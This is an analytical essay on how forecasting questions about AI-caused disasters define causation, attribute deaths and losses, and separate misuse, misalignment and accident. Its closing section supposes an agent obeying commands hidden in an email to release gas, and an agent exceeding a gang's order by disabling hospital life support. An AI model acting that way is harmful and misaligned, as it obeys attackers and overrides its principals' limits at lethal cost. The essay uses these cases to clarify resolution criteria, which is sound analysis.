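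The word "the" also causes trouble when more than one answer can be true. Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster* has traders choose the primary cause of a disaster involving artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks. The options include weak safety protocols, a lack of global coordination and unintended consequences. One disaster could easily involve all three. For example, a race between countries might lead a company to cut back on safeguards, and its system might then do harm that nobody intended.

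### Carlini's two bridges

In Carlini's question, the primary cause is the one legally or morally at fault. The collapse of a bridge that an AI designed and no one reviewed therefore counts. But if an engineer signs off on a design by an AI known to be fallible, the engineer is to blame for the collapse.

The plate is equally thin in both bridges and causes the same damage. The only difference is that a person accepted responsibility for one of the designs. Carlini's rule therefore depends on who was in charge of the decision, and a resolver who applied it by estimating the AI's share of the damage would get the reviewed bridge wrong.

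This rule suits Carlini's purpose, which is to learn how much damage AI systems could do if people trusted them with important decisions. Carlini (2024), *You should forecast the future of AI*, which hosts his original list, defines an AI system as one that can do anything as long as it receives no human input. A design that a person has reviewed reveals less about what such a system would do on its own. But the rule leaves out a lot for someone interested in all the harm that involves AI, because companies can have a person sign off on almost anything.

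The rule also has two gaps. The first comes from its condition that the AI is "known-to-be-fallible". If a system had made fewer errors than human engineers for ten years, an engineer who checked only a sample of its drawings might not be at fault for missing the plate.

Carlini also does not specify what counts as a review. One resolver might argue that a controller who reads out an instruction has adopted it as his own, just as an engineer adopts a drawing by signing it. Another might reply that a review requires a real chance to find the mistake, which a few seconds did not provide. The controller's written duties, his training and the timing of the messages would help the two resolvers decide, but they could still disagree. The criteria could settle this with a minimum standard, for example by counting a human check only if the person had the information, authority and time to reject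 the AI's output.

### Sole cause

A question that requires AI to be the sole cause of a disaster will probably never resolve Yes. No AI system could meet that requirement if "sole" is taken literally. Even the disaster with the unreviewed bridge required a contractor to build the bridge and drivers to cross it. A resolver might read "sole" more loosely, as the only cause worth blaming, but whoever decided to build the bridge without a review could also be blamed.

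The word "sole" is more useful when it applies to the humans. The California Supreme Court describes an older rule about defective products that let a manufacturer cite misuse as a defense only if it proved that unforeseeable abuse or alteration was the "sole reason" the product caused the injury. The defense therefore failed if the defect played any part.

Item PV50 in the Forecasting Research Institute's study has a similar structure. It requires an AI system to be "the cause" of at least 100 deaths, or of more than $1 billion in economic damage, within a year. It excludes an incident only if later analyses attribute it "entirely to human error/malice". This exclusion would not rule out an incident for which a controller was 90% responsible.

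People could still disagree about it in several ways. "The cause" suggests that the AI must be the only or main one, while the exclusion suggests that any real contribution is enough. The exclusion seems the better guide because it is more specific. Analyses may also conflict, and the text doesn't specify whether one report attributing the accident entirely to humans would be enough for a No. Finally, if mistakes by the people who built, tested and installed the AI count as human error, almost every AI accident is entirely human error and PV50 could hardly ever resolve Yes. A question writer can prevent this by limiting "human error" to people who used or supervised the system at the time.

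A disaster alone can't make PV50 resolve Yes. Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the internal workings of AI models, must also believe by 2050 that fully and reliably understanding the largest models will not be feasible by 2060. If he can't be the judge, a panel will nominate another leading expert.

Another item in the study, JC70, requires that a state has killed at least 100,000 people with a contagious biological weapon and that AI played "a major role" in developing it. Reporters or a panel can investigate how the weapon was developed without ranking the causes of deaths or working out how much AI contributed to each one. People could still disagree about what counts as "major", and the item has a third condition, based on superforecasters' estimates of how many people such weapons might kill by 2075.

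### The clauses applied to the three disasters

The table assumes that each disaster is large enough to count under the question, and that an inquiry finds both an AI error and a human failure to catch it. For PV50, the table covers only the condition about harm.

| Causal clause | Unreviewed bridge | Reviewed bridge | Repeated instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substantial factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
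| A proximate cause (extinction study) | Yes in law, but outside the one-year limit | Open in law, and outside the one-year limit | Probably, unless the controller absorbs all the responsibility |
| A primary cause, directly involved in operations, not solely human error (1,000-deaths market) | Doubtful, because a design may not be "operational" | Doubtful for the same reason, and the inquiry may blame the engineer | Yes, if the inquiry cites the instruction as a main cause |
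| Resulting principally from AI deployment (Ragnarök) | Probably | Open | Open |
| The primary cause, by legal or moral fault (Carlini) | Yes | No | Open, depending on whether repeating is reviewing |
| The cause, unless entirely human error or malice (PV50) | Yes | Yes, unless analyses blame the engineer entirely | Yes, unless analyses blame the controller entirely |
| The sole cause | No | No | No |

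The two questions about a primary cause treat these cases in nearly opposite ways. Carlini's wording clearly includes the unreviewed bridge and leaves the air-traffic case open. The 1,000-deaths market clearly includes an instruction such as "safe to proceed" that people follow, if a report cites it as a main cause. But the market requires the AI to be directly involved in the operational chain of events, and the AI finished designing the bridge two years before the collapse, so the bridge may not count. Neither question is stricter in every case, so a forecaster can't derive a probability for one by simply adjusting the other's up or down.

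### Which tests contain the others

Some of the tests are stricter versions of others. If the same resolver applies them to the same event with no further conditions, a sole cause is also the primary cause, the primary cause is also a primary cause, and a primary cause is also a substantial factor. A forecaster who gives "the primary cause" a higher probability than "a substantial factor" has therefore made a mistake.

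The but-for test is hard to place in this order. If an AI system scheduled the delivery of the thin plate, and a later delivery would have contained a sound one, the schedule was a but-for cause of the collapse, but few people would call it a substantial factor. Now suppose a ship hit the bridge at the moment the plate tore, and either event alone would have brought the bridge down. The thin plate would not be a but-for cause, but it could still be a substantial factor under the exception in Section 432.

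Courts disagree about how the two tests are related. Justia's *CACI No. 430. Causation* quotes a California ruling that the substantial-factor test "subsumes" the but-for test, because harm that would have happened anyway normally does not count. In Massachusetts, a judge who gives jurors the substantial-factor test must not also require them to find a but-for cause. The state's highest court now limits the substantial-factor test to cases about asbestos and other toxic substances, where it may be impossible to tell which exposure did the harm. A question writer who wants both tests should therefore ask for both. Similarly, Manifold's question about $1 billion in losses has a but-for clause and also requires the incident to be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output.

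Proximate cause also overlaps with the other tests. An AI that contributed 10% of a harm everyone could foresee might be a proximate cause without being the primary one. An AI could also be the primary cause of a harm outside the foreseeable risk. Suppose an AI-controlled crane drops a load in an empty yard and sets off a buried bomb that nobody knew about. An inquiry might well call the crane's error the primary cause of the deaths, while a court might decide that the error was not a proximate cause because an explosion was not among the risks of careless crane operation.

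### Choosing between loose and strict tests

The main argument for a loose test is that it picks up early warnings. Early accidents are likely to involve people who were supposed to supervise the AI, so a test that requires AI to be "the primary cause" may exclude those accidents. A regulator would want to know about the collision even if the controller deserved most of the blame, because other controllers will still be using the same system. PV50 suits this purpose because the experts interviewed for that study were proposing signs that would change their minds about extinction, and a disaster with shared blame could be such a sign.

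A loose test can count almost everything. Carpenter (1935) points out in *Concurrent Causation* that a machine's inventor is a cause in fact of every injury that would not have happened without the machine. The word "substantial" is meant to exclude such remote contributions, but it excludes few of them if 1.2 percent is enough.

Strict tests exclude trivial involvement, and "the primary cause" is clear in principle because there can be only one. But a resolver may wait years for an inquiry that never ranks the causes. Investigators often have good reasons to blame several causes, including mistakes by the people supervising the AI system, who will usually have missed something. A strict question can then resolve No after a disaster in which AI was heavily involved, and someone who reads only the result could wrongly conclude that AI did little harm.

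For most questions about warning signs, "a primary cause" seems the best compromise, with a sentence saying that other causes may be equally or more important. It excludes the delivery schedule without requiring the AI to have mattered more than the controller. "The primary cause" makes more sense for a question like Carlini's, about what AI does when nobody checks its work. A writer interested in both can publish two questions that differ only in this clause. If the question with "a" resolves Yes and the one with "the" resolves No, readers will know that the AI contributed heavily but was not the leading cause.

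## Harm with many contributing causes

A question with a threshold of 100 deaths needs both a causal test and a way to count deaths. If an AI system was a primary cause of one collision, the resolver can count the victims. Counting is harder when AI makes many separate deaths slightly more likely, because nobody can tell which of the people who died would otherwise have lived.

Suppose 300 users of an AI app for medical advice die of heart attacks within a year, compared with 200 people in an equally large, similar group without the app. A question writer could use an all-or-nothing rule, which counts a whole death if the AI more likely than not caused it and nothing otherwise. A fractional rule counts part of each death, such as a third. The writer could also use an expected total, which is an estimate of how many more users died than would have died without the AI and doesn't require judging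 individual deaths.

American lawmakers once faced a similar choice about radiation and cancer. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes a proposal by Senator Orrin Hatch to pay each exposed patient a fraction of full compensation. It also describes legislation that would have paid patients in full, but only if there was a more than 50% chance that the exposure had caused their disease.

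### The probability of causation

Both schemes depend on the probability of causation, which is the chance that a given harm would not have occurred without the exposure. Here the exposure is using the app, and the harm is a fatal heart attack within the year. Tian and Pearl (2013) call this the probability of necessity in *Probabilities of Causation*. It applies only to people who used the app and died, so it differs from the risk the app poses to a new user.

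Nobody can observe this probability directly, but epidemiologists can often estimate it from the relative risk, RR. This is the risk of death among users, *r*₁, divided by the risk among comparable people who don't use the app, *r*₀. In a group of *n* users, *nr*₁ people die. Without the app, *nr*₀ of them would have died, so the excess is *nr*₁ − *nr*₀. The chance that a randomly chosen death belongs to the excess is therefore

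(*nr*₁ − *nr*₀) / *nr*₁ = 1 − *r*₀/*r*₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1)/RR.

In the example, RR is 300/200, or 1.5, and the probability of causation is 0.5/1.5, or one third. If RR were 2, the probability would be one half. That is why, as Tian and Pearl note, courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible.

The formula needs two assumptions. One is no confounding, which means that the comparison group shows what would have happened to the users without the app. People who ask an app about chest pain may already have worse hearts than people who don't. If 250 of the deaths among users would have happened anyway, the app added only 50, and the probability of causation is one sixth. Such a difference between the groups could explain much of a relative risk as small as 1.5.

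The other assumption is that the app never prevented a death. Suppose it saved 50 people by sending them to hospital in time. If total deaths were still 100 higher than without the app, the app must have killed 150 people, and the probability of causation is one half. Tian and Pearl show that without this assumption, (RR − 1)/RR is only a lower bound on that probability, provided there is no confounding. An AI system that gives good advice to most people and terrible advice to a few could have a relative risk of 1 and still kill people.

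### Counting the 300 deaths

If both assumptions hold and nothing else distinguishes the users, each of the 300 deaths has a one-in-three chance of being due to the app. Because no single death is more likely than not to have been caused by the app, an all-or-nothing rule would record no deaths, although the app caused about 100.

| Counting rule | Deaths recorded at RR = 1.5 | Deaths recorded at RR = 2.1 |
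|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, above 50% | 0 | 300 |
| A fraction of each death | 100 | 157 |
| Expected total for the group | 100 | 157 |

When the relative risk passes 2, the all-or-nothing count jumps from none of the deaths to all of them, going from undercounting the toll by 100 to overcounting it by 143. A forecaster would have to predict whether the published estimate will be above or below 2, which may depend on how researchers choose their comparison group.

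Better evidence about individuals also changes the all-or-nothing count. Suppose investigators read the users' conversations and find that the app had told 60 of them to ignore their chest pain. If the probability of causation is 90% for those 60 and about 19% for the other 240, the expected total is still 100, but the all-or-nothing count rises from 0 to 60. This rule therefore works well when there are good records of each case, but poorly for small increases in risk across a large population. Deaths after chatbot conversations have features of both, because there may be a full transcript but the person may already have been at high risk.

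The fractional rule gives the same answer as the expected total here, but it takes more work if someone has to assess each death separately, because the expected total needs only group statistics. The expected total can also be quite precise even though nobody can identify which deaths the app caused. If the relative risk is exactly 1.5 and the deaths are independent, there is about a 99% chance that the app caused between 80 and 120 of them.

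The relative risk is usually the larger source of error. If its plausible range is 1.2 to 1.9, the expected total ranges from 50 to 142. A question about whether AI caused at least 100 deaths should specify whether the best estimate or the low end of the range must be at least 100.

Most existing questions about AI disasters don't mention any of this. A resolver would probably read "100 deaths" as 100 identifiable people, and a statistical study showing 100 excess deaths might not count. Even the exception for diffuse harm in Manifold's 1,000-deaths question might not help, because an investigation must attribute the deaths "primarily" to AI, and the app was probably not responsible for any particular death.

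### Deaths that would have happened later

An annual count of excess deaths misses deaths that the app moved earlier within the same year. If the app killed people in March who would otherwise have died in October, the year's total would be the same as without the app. The excess would not include these deaths, even though each person lost seven months of life.

Greenland and Robins call a case an excess case if it would not have occurred by the end of the period without the exposure. They call it an etiologic case if the exposure played any part in causing it, which includes cases that the exposure only brought forward. In one of their examples, 24 people exposed to radiation develop leukaemia within 20 years, and 18 would have done so without it, so the excess is 6, or 25% of the cases.

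The radiation might have caused mutations in 6 people and had no effect on the other 18, or it might have harmed all 24 by making every case develop five years early. The data would look identical, and a larger study would not help, because telling the two apart requires knowing how the radiation causes the disease. The 1988 paper concludes that using the excess fraction as the probability of causation can be biased against patients. *Causal models in epidemiology* adds that the standard methods generally underestimate the number of cases related to an exposure by an unknown amount.

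The claim that none of the 300 deaths was more likely than not due to the app therefore depends on how the question defines the harm. If a death counts when the person would not have died this year without the app, the claim is true, provided the assumptions above hold. If a death counts when the person would not have died that day, the claim could be false. Courts usually accept the second, broader definition. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, they treat an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later or not at all.

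Greenland and Robins give rabies as an extreme example of this. Before modern life support, it killed everyone who developed symptoms. But all of those people would have died within 120 years anyway, so over that period rabies caused no excess deaths. A question about excess deaths from AI therefore needs a fixed period, and one year seems more sensible than fifty. When timing matters most, they suggest estimating years of life lost, which distinguishes an app that shortens lives by a week from one that shortens them by decades.

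### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

At a hypothetical delivery company, an AI dispatcher gives some drivers tight schedules, and managers give some drivers long shifts. The yearly death rate from crashes per 100,000 drivers is 1 for those with neither, 2 for those with only tight schedules, 5 for those with only long shifts, and 10 for those with both. The groups are otherwise alike.

Suppose 100 drivers who had both AI schedules and long shifts died. Without the AI schedules, 50 would have died, so AI accounts for 50% of the deaths. Without the long shifts, 20 would have died, so the shifts account for 80%. The two shares add up to 130%, even though 10 of the drivers would have died without either.

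Both calculations are correct. In the simplest case, 40 of the deaths required both the schedules and the shifts, so both shares include them. Greenland and Robins make the same point about lung cancer in people who smoked and worked with asbestos. If 50 of 100 deaths are "due to AI", more than 50 can still be due to other causes.

A fractional question whose shares must add up has to divide the overlap between causes. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* discusses an approach that Eide and Gefeller introduced, which removes the causes one after another and averages each cause's effect over every possible order. Removing the AI schedules first prevents 50 deaths, and then removing the long shifts prevents another 40. In the other order, removing the shifts prevents 80 deaths and then removing the schedules prevents another 10. The averages are 30 deaths for the AI and 60 for the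 shifts, and the remaining 10 deaths would have happened anyway.

This splits the 40 overlapping deaths equally, which the data don't require. Greenland and Robins consider the division a legal problem rather than a scientific one. They report that courts at the time usually made the party responsible for the asbestos fully compensate smokers with lung cancer.

### Degree of responsibility and the Shapley value

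The same problem arises in a single accident, such as the hospital deaths. If the AI model's wrong dose, the nurse's skipped check and the broken alarm were all needed to cause the deaths, the probability of causation is 1 for each. Any fraction assigned to the AI therefore has to mean its share of responsibility. Juries assign such shares when they divide fault, as in the Benavides case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software.

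Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is also 1 for each failure, since nothing else has to change before the outcome depends on it.

The Shapley value divides a fixed total instead. For this accident, we imagine correcting the three failures one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and note which correction saves the patients. The first correction always saves them, and each failure comes first in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3. This is the same averaging as in the delivery example.

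If the accident killed 240 people, multiplying deaths by the degree of responsibility would attribute all 240 to the AI. Using Shapley shares would attribute 80, which is too few for a question with a threshold of 100.

The Shapley share also depends on how many causes the resolver lists. If an inquiry finds that the deaths also required a manager's decision to cut the night staff, the AI's share falls to 1/4 and its count to 60, although the AI's behavior is unchanged. Its degree of responsibility remains 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) states that the degree of responsibility is designed for comparisons across different models of events, while a value based on Shapley's method compares the participants within one model.

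Shapley shares are better than degrees of responsibility at ranking causes. Suppose an AI monitor fails to warn that a patient is deteriorating, and neither the nurse nor the doctor is watching for warnings. The patient would have lived if the monitor had worked and at least one of them had been watching. Each of the three failures has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other failure must be fixed before fixing this one would save the patient. But saving the patient always requires the monitor, while the nurse and the doctor could replace each other, so the Shapley shares are 2/3 for the monitor and 1/6 for each person. A resolver looking for "the primary cause" can pick the monitor based on these shares, but not based on the degrees of responsibility, which are tied.

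A degree of 1/2 also doesn't mean that a cause did half of the damage. In an example Chockler and Halpern use, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy has 0. A fractional question based on these numbers would attribute half of the damage to Suzy and the rest to nobody.

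Either measure would be hard to defend as the correct one, because both are conventions for dividing something that has no natural division. A question writer who wants fractions should therefore name the method and list the causes that can receive a share. For most questions, it is simpler to count every death in an accident that passes the causal test, and to use fractions only for statistical harm, where they can estimate an actual number of people.

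### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial damage raises the same problems, and the best-documented example involves trading software. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It recovered nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen minutes, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

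Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its account of the main events. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as other people traded more.

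The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price stabilised and began to recover.

The regulators did not blame the program alone. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit." Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day, and buyers were already scarce when the big order arrived.

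Many people suspected high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade during regular market hours that day and on the three days before. The relationship between these traders' holdings and prices did not change during the crash. The combined net holdings of these traders and the slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000.

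This is good evidence that the high-frequency traders didn't suddenly change their behaviour. It doesn't settle whether the crash would have happened without them, because traders can be necessary to a crash even when they behave as usual. The study also doesn't independently confirm the regulators' report, which relied partly on an early version of the same analysis.

### The trader in London

Five years later, prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home. He had used a modified trading program for "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC (2015) alleged that on the day of the crash he put nearly $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for over two hours. It alleged that this contributed to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, which contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

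HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) quotes the CFTC's head of enforcement describing Sarao as "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance, and the imbalance as one of the conditions behind the crash. This is a chain of partial causes, so someone could be responsible for half of the imbalance and still have had very little effect on the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, in a passage quoted in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. They blamed market conditions combined with a large sell order carried out in a particularly disruptive way. Fortune (2016) reported that they had studied the day's trading at the millisecond level.

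Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing in November 2016. The plea summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* covers years of fake orders and at least $12.8 million in gains, but doesn't mention the crash. However, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), he admitted all of the CFTC's allegations, including that he contributed to the conditions behind the crash, and agreed never to deny them publicly.

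A resolver should give this admission limited weight as evidence of causation, because it was part of a settlement and no trial tested whether the crash would have happened without Sarao. The order applies the words "but for" to individual trades that other people would not otherwise have made, not to the crash. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, the Los Angeles Times reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

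### How the causal tests treat the crash

The fund's program followed a simple rule, and few people would call it AI today. But suppose both programs count as AI and the forecasting question is whether AI caused the crash.

| Test | The fund's sell program | Sarao's spoofing program |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Probably, if the fund would otherwise have sold more slowly | Probably not |
| A substantial factor | Yes | Open |
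| A proximate cause | Probably, since a price collapse is an obvious risk of selling at any price | Open, since he meant to lower prices but may not have foreseen a crash |
| A primary cause | Yes | Probably not |
| The primary cause | Open | No |
| The sole cause | No | No |

Whether the crash would have happened but for the sell program depends on what the program is compared with. Without the order, there would probably have been no crash. But a human trader told to sell 75,000 contracts at any price within the hour might have caused one too, in which case the instruction mattered more than the software. Whether the program was "the primary cause" is also unsettled, because the regulators described the order as the trigger, while Chilton emphasised that several things had gone wrong.

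The probability of causation is little help here because its formula requires a group of similar events with and without the exposure, and there was only one crash of this kind to study. A resolver could still give a personal probability that the crash would not have happened without the program, but that would be a judgment rather than a measured rate.

### A trillion dollars, briefly

The crash temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016). That figure comes from multiplying the fall in each company's share price by its number of shares, including shares whose owners did not sell that afternoon and so lost nothing.

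People who sold at the bottom did lose money. If someone sold a $60 share for $20 and the price recovered, the seller lost $40 and the buyer gained $40. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% different from those a few minutes earlier. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* says the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. The cancellations reversed many of these transfers. The lasting loss to everyone combined was therefore a tiny part of $1 trillion, though no official figure seems to exist.

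Manifold's question about $1 billion in losses excludes temporary, zero-sum market crashes and gives the 2010 crash as an example. A question that only requires "$1 billion in damage" would leave the resolver to choose among market value lost at the lowest point, losses by people who sold, and the net loss to society. A question writer could instead count only market value that has not recovered a day later. Waiting a month would be riskier because prices would by then reflect other news, such as the reports from Europe that were already worrying traders in 2010.

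For this crash, how damage is measured matters far more than the AI's share of the cause. If the thin market, the sell program and the order imbalance were all necessary, the program's Shapley share would be one third, or about $330 billion of the value briefly lost. Its share would have to be below 0.1% for the attributed loss to fall under a $1 billion threshold. If only lasting losses count, even a 100% share might not reach that threshold.

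## Separating misuse, misalignment and accident

Harm can meet all of a question's tests for causation by AI and still not count, because many question writers add a clause about intention. Some count only harm that nobody intended. Others count only harm by a system pursuing its own aims, and exclude harm that a person used the system to cause. To apply these clauses, a resolver has to distinguish between misuse, misalignment and accident, which researchers define in different ways.

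### Five ways to sort AI harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts risks from AI into four groups. In misuse, a user has the AI do harm that its developer did not want. In misalignment, the AI does harm knowing that its developer would object. In a mistake, the AI does harm without knowing it. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Under this scheme, the tenfold dose in the hospital story is a mistake if the system had no sign that the dose was dangerous, and may be misalignment if it did. To decide between them, a resolver would need to find out what the system had worked out about the dose, which is much harder than finding out what it recommended.

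The MIT AI Risk Initiative's causal taxonomy classifies each risk by three criteria: whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. A terrorist who gets bomb instructions from a chatbot is a human acting intentionally after deployment. The tenfold dose comes from an AI acting unintentionally after deployment. But the taxonomy allows only one cause per risk, with "other" for unclear cases, so it can't list both the nurse and the dosing system.

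Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found six mechanisms of harm in reports from the AI Incident Database. Three are intentional. In harm by design, the developer built the system to do harm. In misuse, only the user intends harm. In an attack, an outsider interferes with the system.

The other three are unintentional. An AI failure is an error, a malfunction or a biased output. A failure of human oversight occurs when the people supervising a system don't catch its errors. In one British case, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious. Staff still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on the results. Integration harm comes from a system that works as intended in the wrong setting. Chicago's gunfire detectors sent police out about 70 times a day,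 and officers then reached emergency callers more slowly. A question that requires the AI to malfunction would exclude this kind of harm.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. It classifies an event as unintentional if nobody intended the killing, and otherwise sorts it by who did: a state, another institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. To keep the categories separate, it puts each event into the first one that fits, in that order. If a misaligned AI tricked a government into a war of extermination, the event would therefore go under states, even though the AI also intended the deaths.

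They also treat an event as intentional if somebody meant to kill only some of the victims, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. In one of their scenarios, governments program red lines into fleets of armed drones, and automatic counterattacks escalate until almost everyone is dead. This counts as intentional even though no government wanted that outcome.

The editors of the AI Incident Database let the categories overlap. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor describe misuse, failure and security as lenses that can apply to the same event. A scam with a faked video is misuse even if the video software worked perfectly. If somebody manipulates a support chatbot into handing over a customer's account, an editor could view it as a security incident, misuse by the attacker and a failure of the chatbot.

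### Whose intention the question is about

Item CX50 in the study by McCaslin and colleagues requires AI systems to cause more than a million deaths by 2050, in one incident or in related incidents within a year. A panel must find that no human with "at least nominal control" over the AI's relevant decisions intended these deaths. A panel must also find, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident over the next three years by less than 10%. In a comparison of the study's items with popular questions on forecasting platforms, superforecasters expected to learn more about the risk of extinction from CX50 than from any other question.

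The word "nominal" covers a general who formally commands an autonomous weapon but can't stop it in practice. If he wanted the deaths, they don't count. A hacker who takes over the weapon has no formal authority, but "at least nominal" suggests that actual control is enough. The panel also has to decide what "these deaths" covers. Suppose the general ordered a strike that he expected to kill 1,000 people, and the system killed a million. The panel could reasonably find that he did not intend a million deaths, but under Critch and Tsimerman's rule the whole event would be intentional.

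ZD40, another item in the study, requires that privately developed and deployed AI systems cause 1,000 "accidental" deaths or a certain amount of accidental damage by 2040. Accidental means "unintended by the groups that designed or deployed the AI systems". The intentions of anyone outside those groups don't seem to matter, so if a poisoner uses a chatbot to plan murders, the deaths may count as accidental.

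Whether the poisoner's use of the chatbot makes the deaths accidental depends on who counts as its deployer. Hoffmann defines a deployer as a business that offers an AI system to its customers, who are the users. The poisoner is then only a user, and the deaths are accidental. Atherton and McGregor define a deployer more broadly, as a person or organisation that operated, authorised or "intentionally used" the system, and they include attackers among their examples. Under their definition, the poisoner is a deployer and the deaths are not accidental.

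Whether fraud by strangers counts as accidental could decide how ZD40 resolves. The expert behind the item was worried about companies paying over $1 billion for harm done by misaligned AI. Its damage threshold is 0.001% of world GDP in 2040, or $1.5 billion if world GDP is then $150 trillion, and it gives no date from which to start counting damage. If such fraud counts as accidental, losses to criminals using cloned voices could meet the threshold without any misaligned AI.

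A resolver may also be unable to tell what the system's designers intended. Hoffmann checked her mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents. In 48 of them, she could not tell whether somebody had built the system to do harm or had misused an ordinary one, because outsiders rarely know which model is involved. ZD40 would exclude harm from a system built for that purpose but might include harm from the misuse of an ordinary one.

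Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is "merely" a tool or assistant, such as in war. It also requires that the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted its actions. This requirement becomes harder to meet over time, because each published warning makes similar incidents easier to predict. By the time an AI system can kill a million people, researchers may have described its likely failures so thoroughly that hardly any would be unexpected.

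### Bombs, skipped checks and instructed disasters

Oleg Eterevsky, who wrote Manifold's question about $1 billion in losses, gives more weight to who planned the harm than to who wanted it. He does not count an AI that people use as a tool, as they would the image editor Photoshop. He does count a campaign of faked or libellous material that people start but an AI largely leads. Traders tested this rule in the comments.

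Someone asked whether a disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it. Eterevsky replied that it does if the person leaves the details to the AI, but not if the AI is something like a research assistant. The market can therefore resolve Yes even if the AI is perfectly obedient, so anyone who reads its probability as the chance of a rogue AI will overestimate that chance.

Eterevsky gave the example of terrorists who use ChatGPT to build a bomb. The answer is No if they could have followed a manual instead, and Yes if ChatGPT invents a new type of bomb that makes a much bigger explosion. This fits his requirement that the incident would not have happened without the AI, but the two examples don't cover the cases in between. For instance, a chatbot might find a wiring mistake that would have stopped an ordinary bomb from going off. The deaths would not have happened without the chatbot,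 even though it invented nothing.

Another trader asked about people who fail to check on an AI when their contract requires regular checks. Eterevsky called this "a clear YES". He was more hesitant about faulty code that an AI wrote and a human reviewed, edited and submitted, because nobody blames AI for bugs in code written with autocomplete. By these answers, a disaster counts if nobody reviewed the AI's work, but even a careless review can exclude it. Carlini's rule treats the two bridges in the same way.

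### Four questions for a resolver

The clauses above depend on a small number of facts, which a resolver can establish before choosing any label.

1. Did a person intend this harm? Wanting some lesser or different harm is not enough for a Yes.
2. Did the AI go beyond its instructions? If so, the resolver also has to ask whether it was pursuing something, which suggests misalignment, or simply got something wrong, which suggests an accident.
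3. Did an outsider take control of the AI?
4. Did the people running the AI ignore a fault they knew about?

All four questions are worth answering even after a Yes, because one event can get a Yes on several of them. Four hypothetical disasters show how the answers combine.

Suppose a terrorist asks a chatbot how to build an ordinary bomb and uses the answer to kill people. This is misuse, because he intended the harm and the chatbot did what he asked. It may also be a failure of the chatbot's safeguards. If the company knew that the safeguards let such requests through, the answer to the question about known faults is Yes as well.

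An attacker can **hijack an agent**, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. For example, an attacker hides commands in an email to an agent that runs a chemical plant, and the agent follows them and releases gas that kills people. The attacker intended the deaths and took control of the agent, which went beyond its operator's instructions only because it obeyed the attacker's. This is both an attack and misuse of the system by the attacker.

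**An agent that exceeds a harmful order.** A gang orders an agent to lock one hospital's billing computers until the hospital pays. To increase the pressure, the agent disables life-support equipment in 40 hospitals, and patients die. This is misuse because the gang intended harm, and misalignment because the agent went beyond the harm the gang intended. If the agent had reached the other hospitals through a simple programming error, the case would be misuse and an accident.

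**Negligent supervision.** A water company's AI controls the chemicals in the drinking water. Engineers have warned that it misreads a sensor, but managers leave it running and skip the weekly checks. Its next error kills people. Nobody intended the deaths and the AI was not pursuing any goal, so this is an accident involving a failure of human oversight.

The table applies four of the questions to these cases. It assumes that each disaster is large enough, that the AI passes the causal test, and that any conditions unrelated to intention or foresight are met.

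| Disaster | CX50 | ZD40 | Eterevsky's market | Rogue-AI market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist's query | Open, since the user and the company each control part of what the chatbot does | Counts, unless the terrorist is a deployer | Does not count | Does not count |
| Hijacked agent | Probably does not count, because the attacker had real control | Counts, unless the attacker is a deployer | Depends on whether the attacker or the agent planned the release | Probably does not count |
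| Agent that exceeds a harmful order | Counts | Counts | Probably counts | Open, since the agent began as the gang's tool |
| Negligent supervision | Counts | Counts | Counts | Does not count, because the managers knew of the fault |

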